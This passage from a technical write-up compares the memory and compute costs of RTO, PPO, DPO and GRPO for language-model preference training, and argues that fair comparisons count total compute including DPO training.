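A smaller DPO model from the same family could reduce the extra memory and compute. With a 1B DPO model and its own 1B reference model, RTO would need about 166 GB before offloading, only 4 GB more than PPO with the small critic and reward model. RTO would still need the 8B reference model for the KL penalty. Training the DPO model would take about 1 unit of work per pair instead of 8. The reward might be weaker, though, since DPO barely improved the two small models that Gao and colleagues tested.

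### Comparing methods at equal compute

A method that performs better after the same number of updates can still perform worse with the same amount of compute. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* tested token rewards estimated by sampling several continuations from different points in a solution. These continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. The method led ordinary GRPO by 1.5 percentage points after the same number of updates, but trailed it by 14.3 points with the same number of generated tokens and by 7.8 points with the same training time.

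Log-ratio rewards require no continuations, so RTO is much less likely than methods that need them to lose its lead when PPO gets equal training time. If each RTO step took 8% longer, PPO could make only 8% more updates in the same time. The rest of RTO's extra time is mostly DPO training. Zhong and colleagues saw little gain from training beyond one epoch, so giving PPO that extra time might not help it much.

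RTO's result with an eighth of the data represents a smaller proportional saving in compute when preparation is included. If the DPO model and reward model were still trained on all the preference pairs, training them would take about ten times as much compute as scoring and updating on the smaller set of prompts. RTO would still avoid seven eighths of the generation, which is usually the slowest part of PPO. A fair comparison would give RTO and PPO the same total GPU-hours, with DPO training included in RTO's total.
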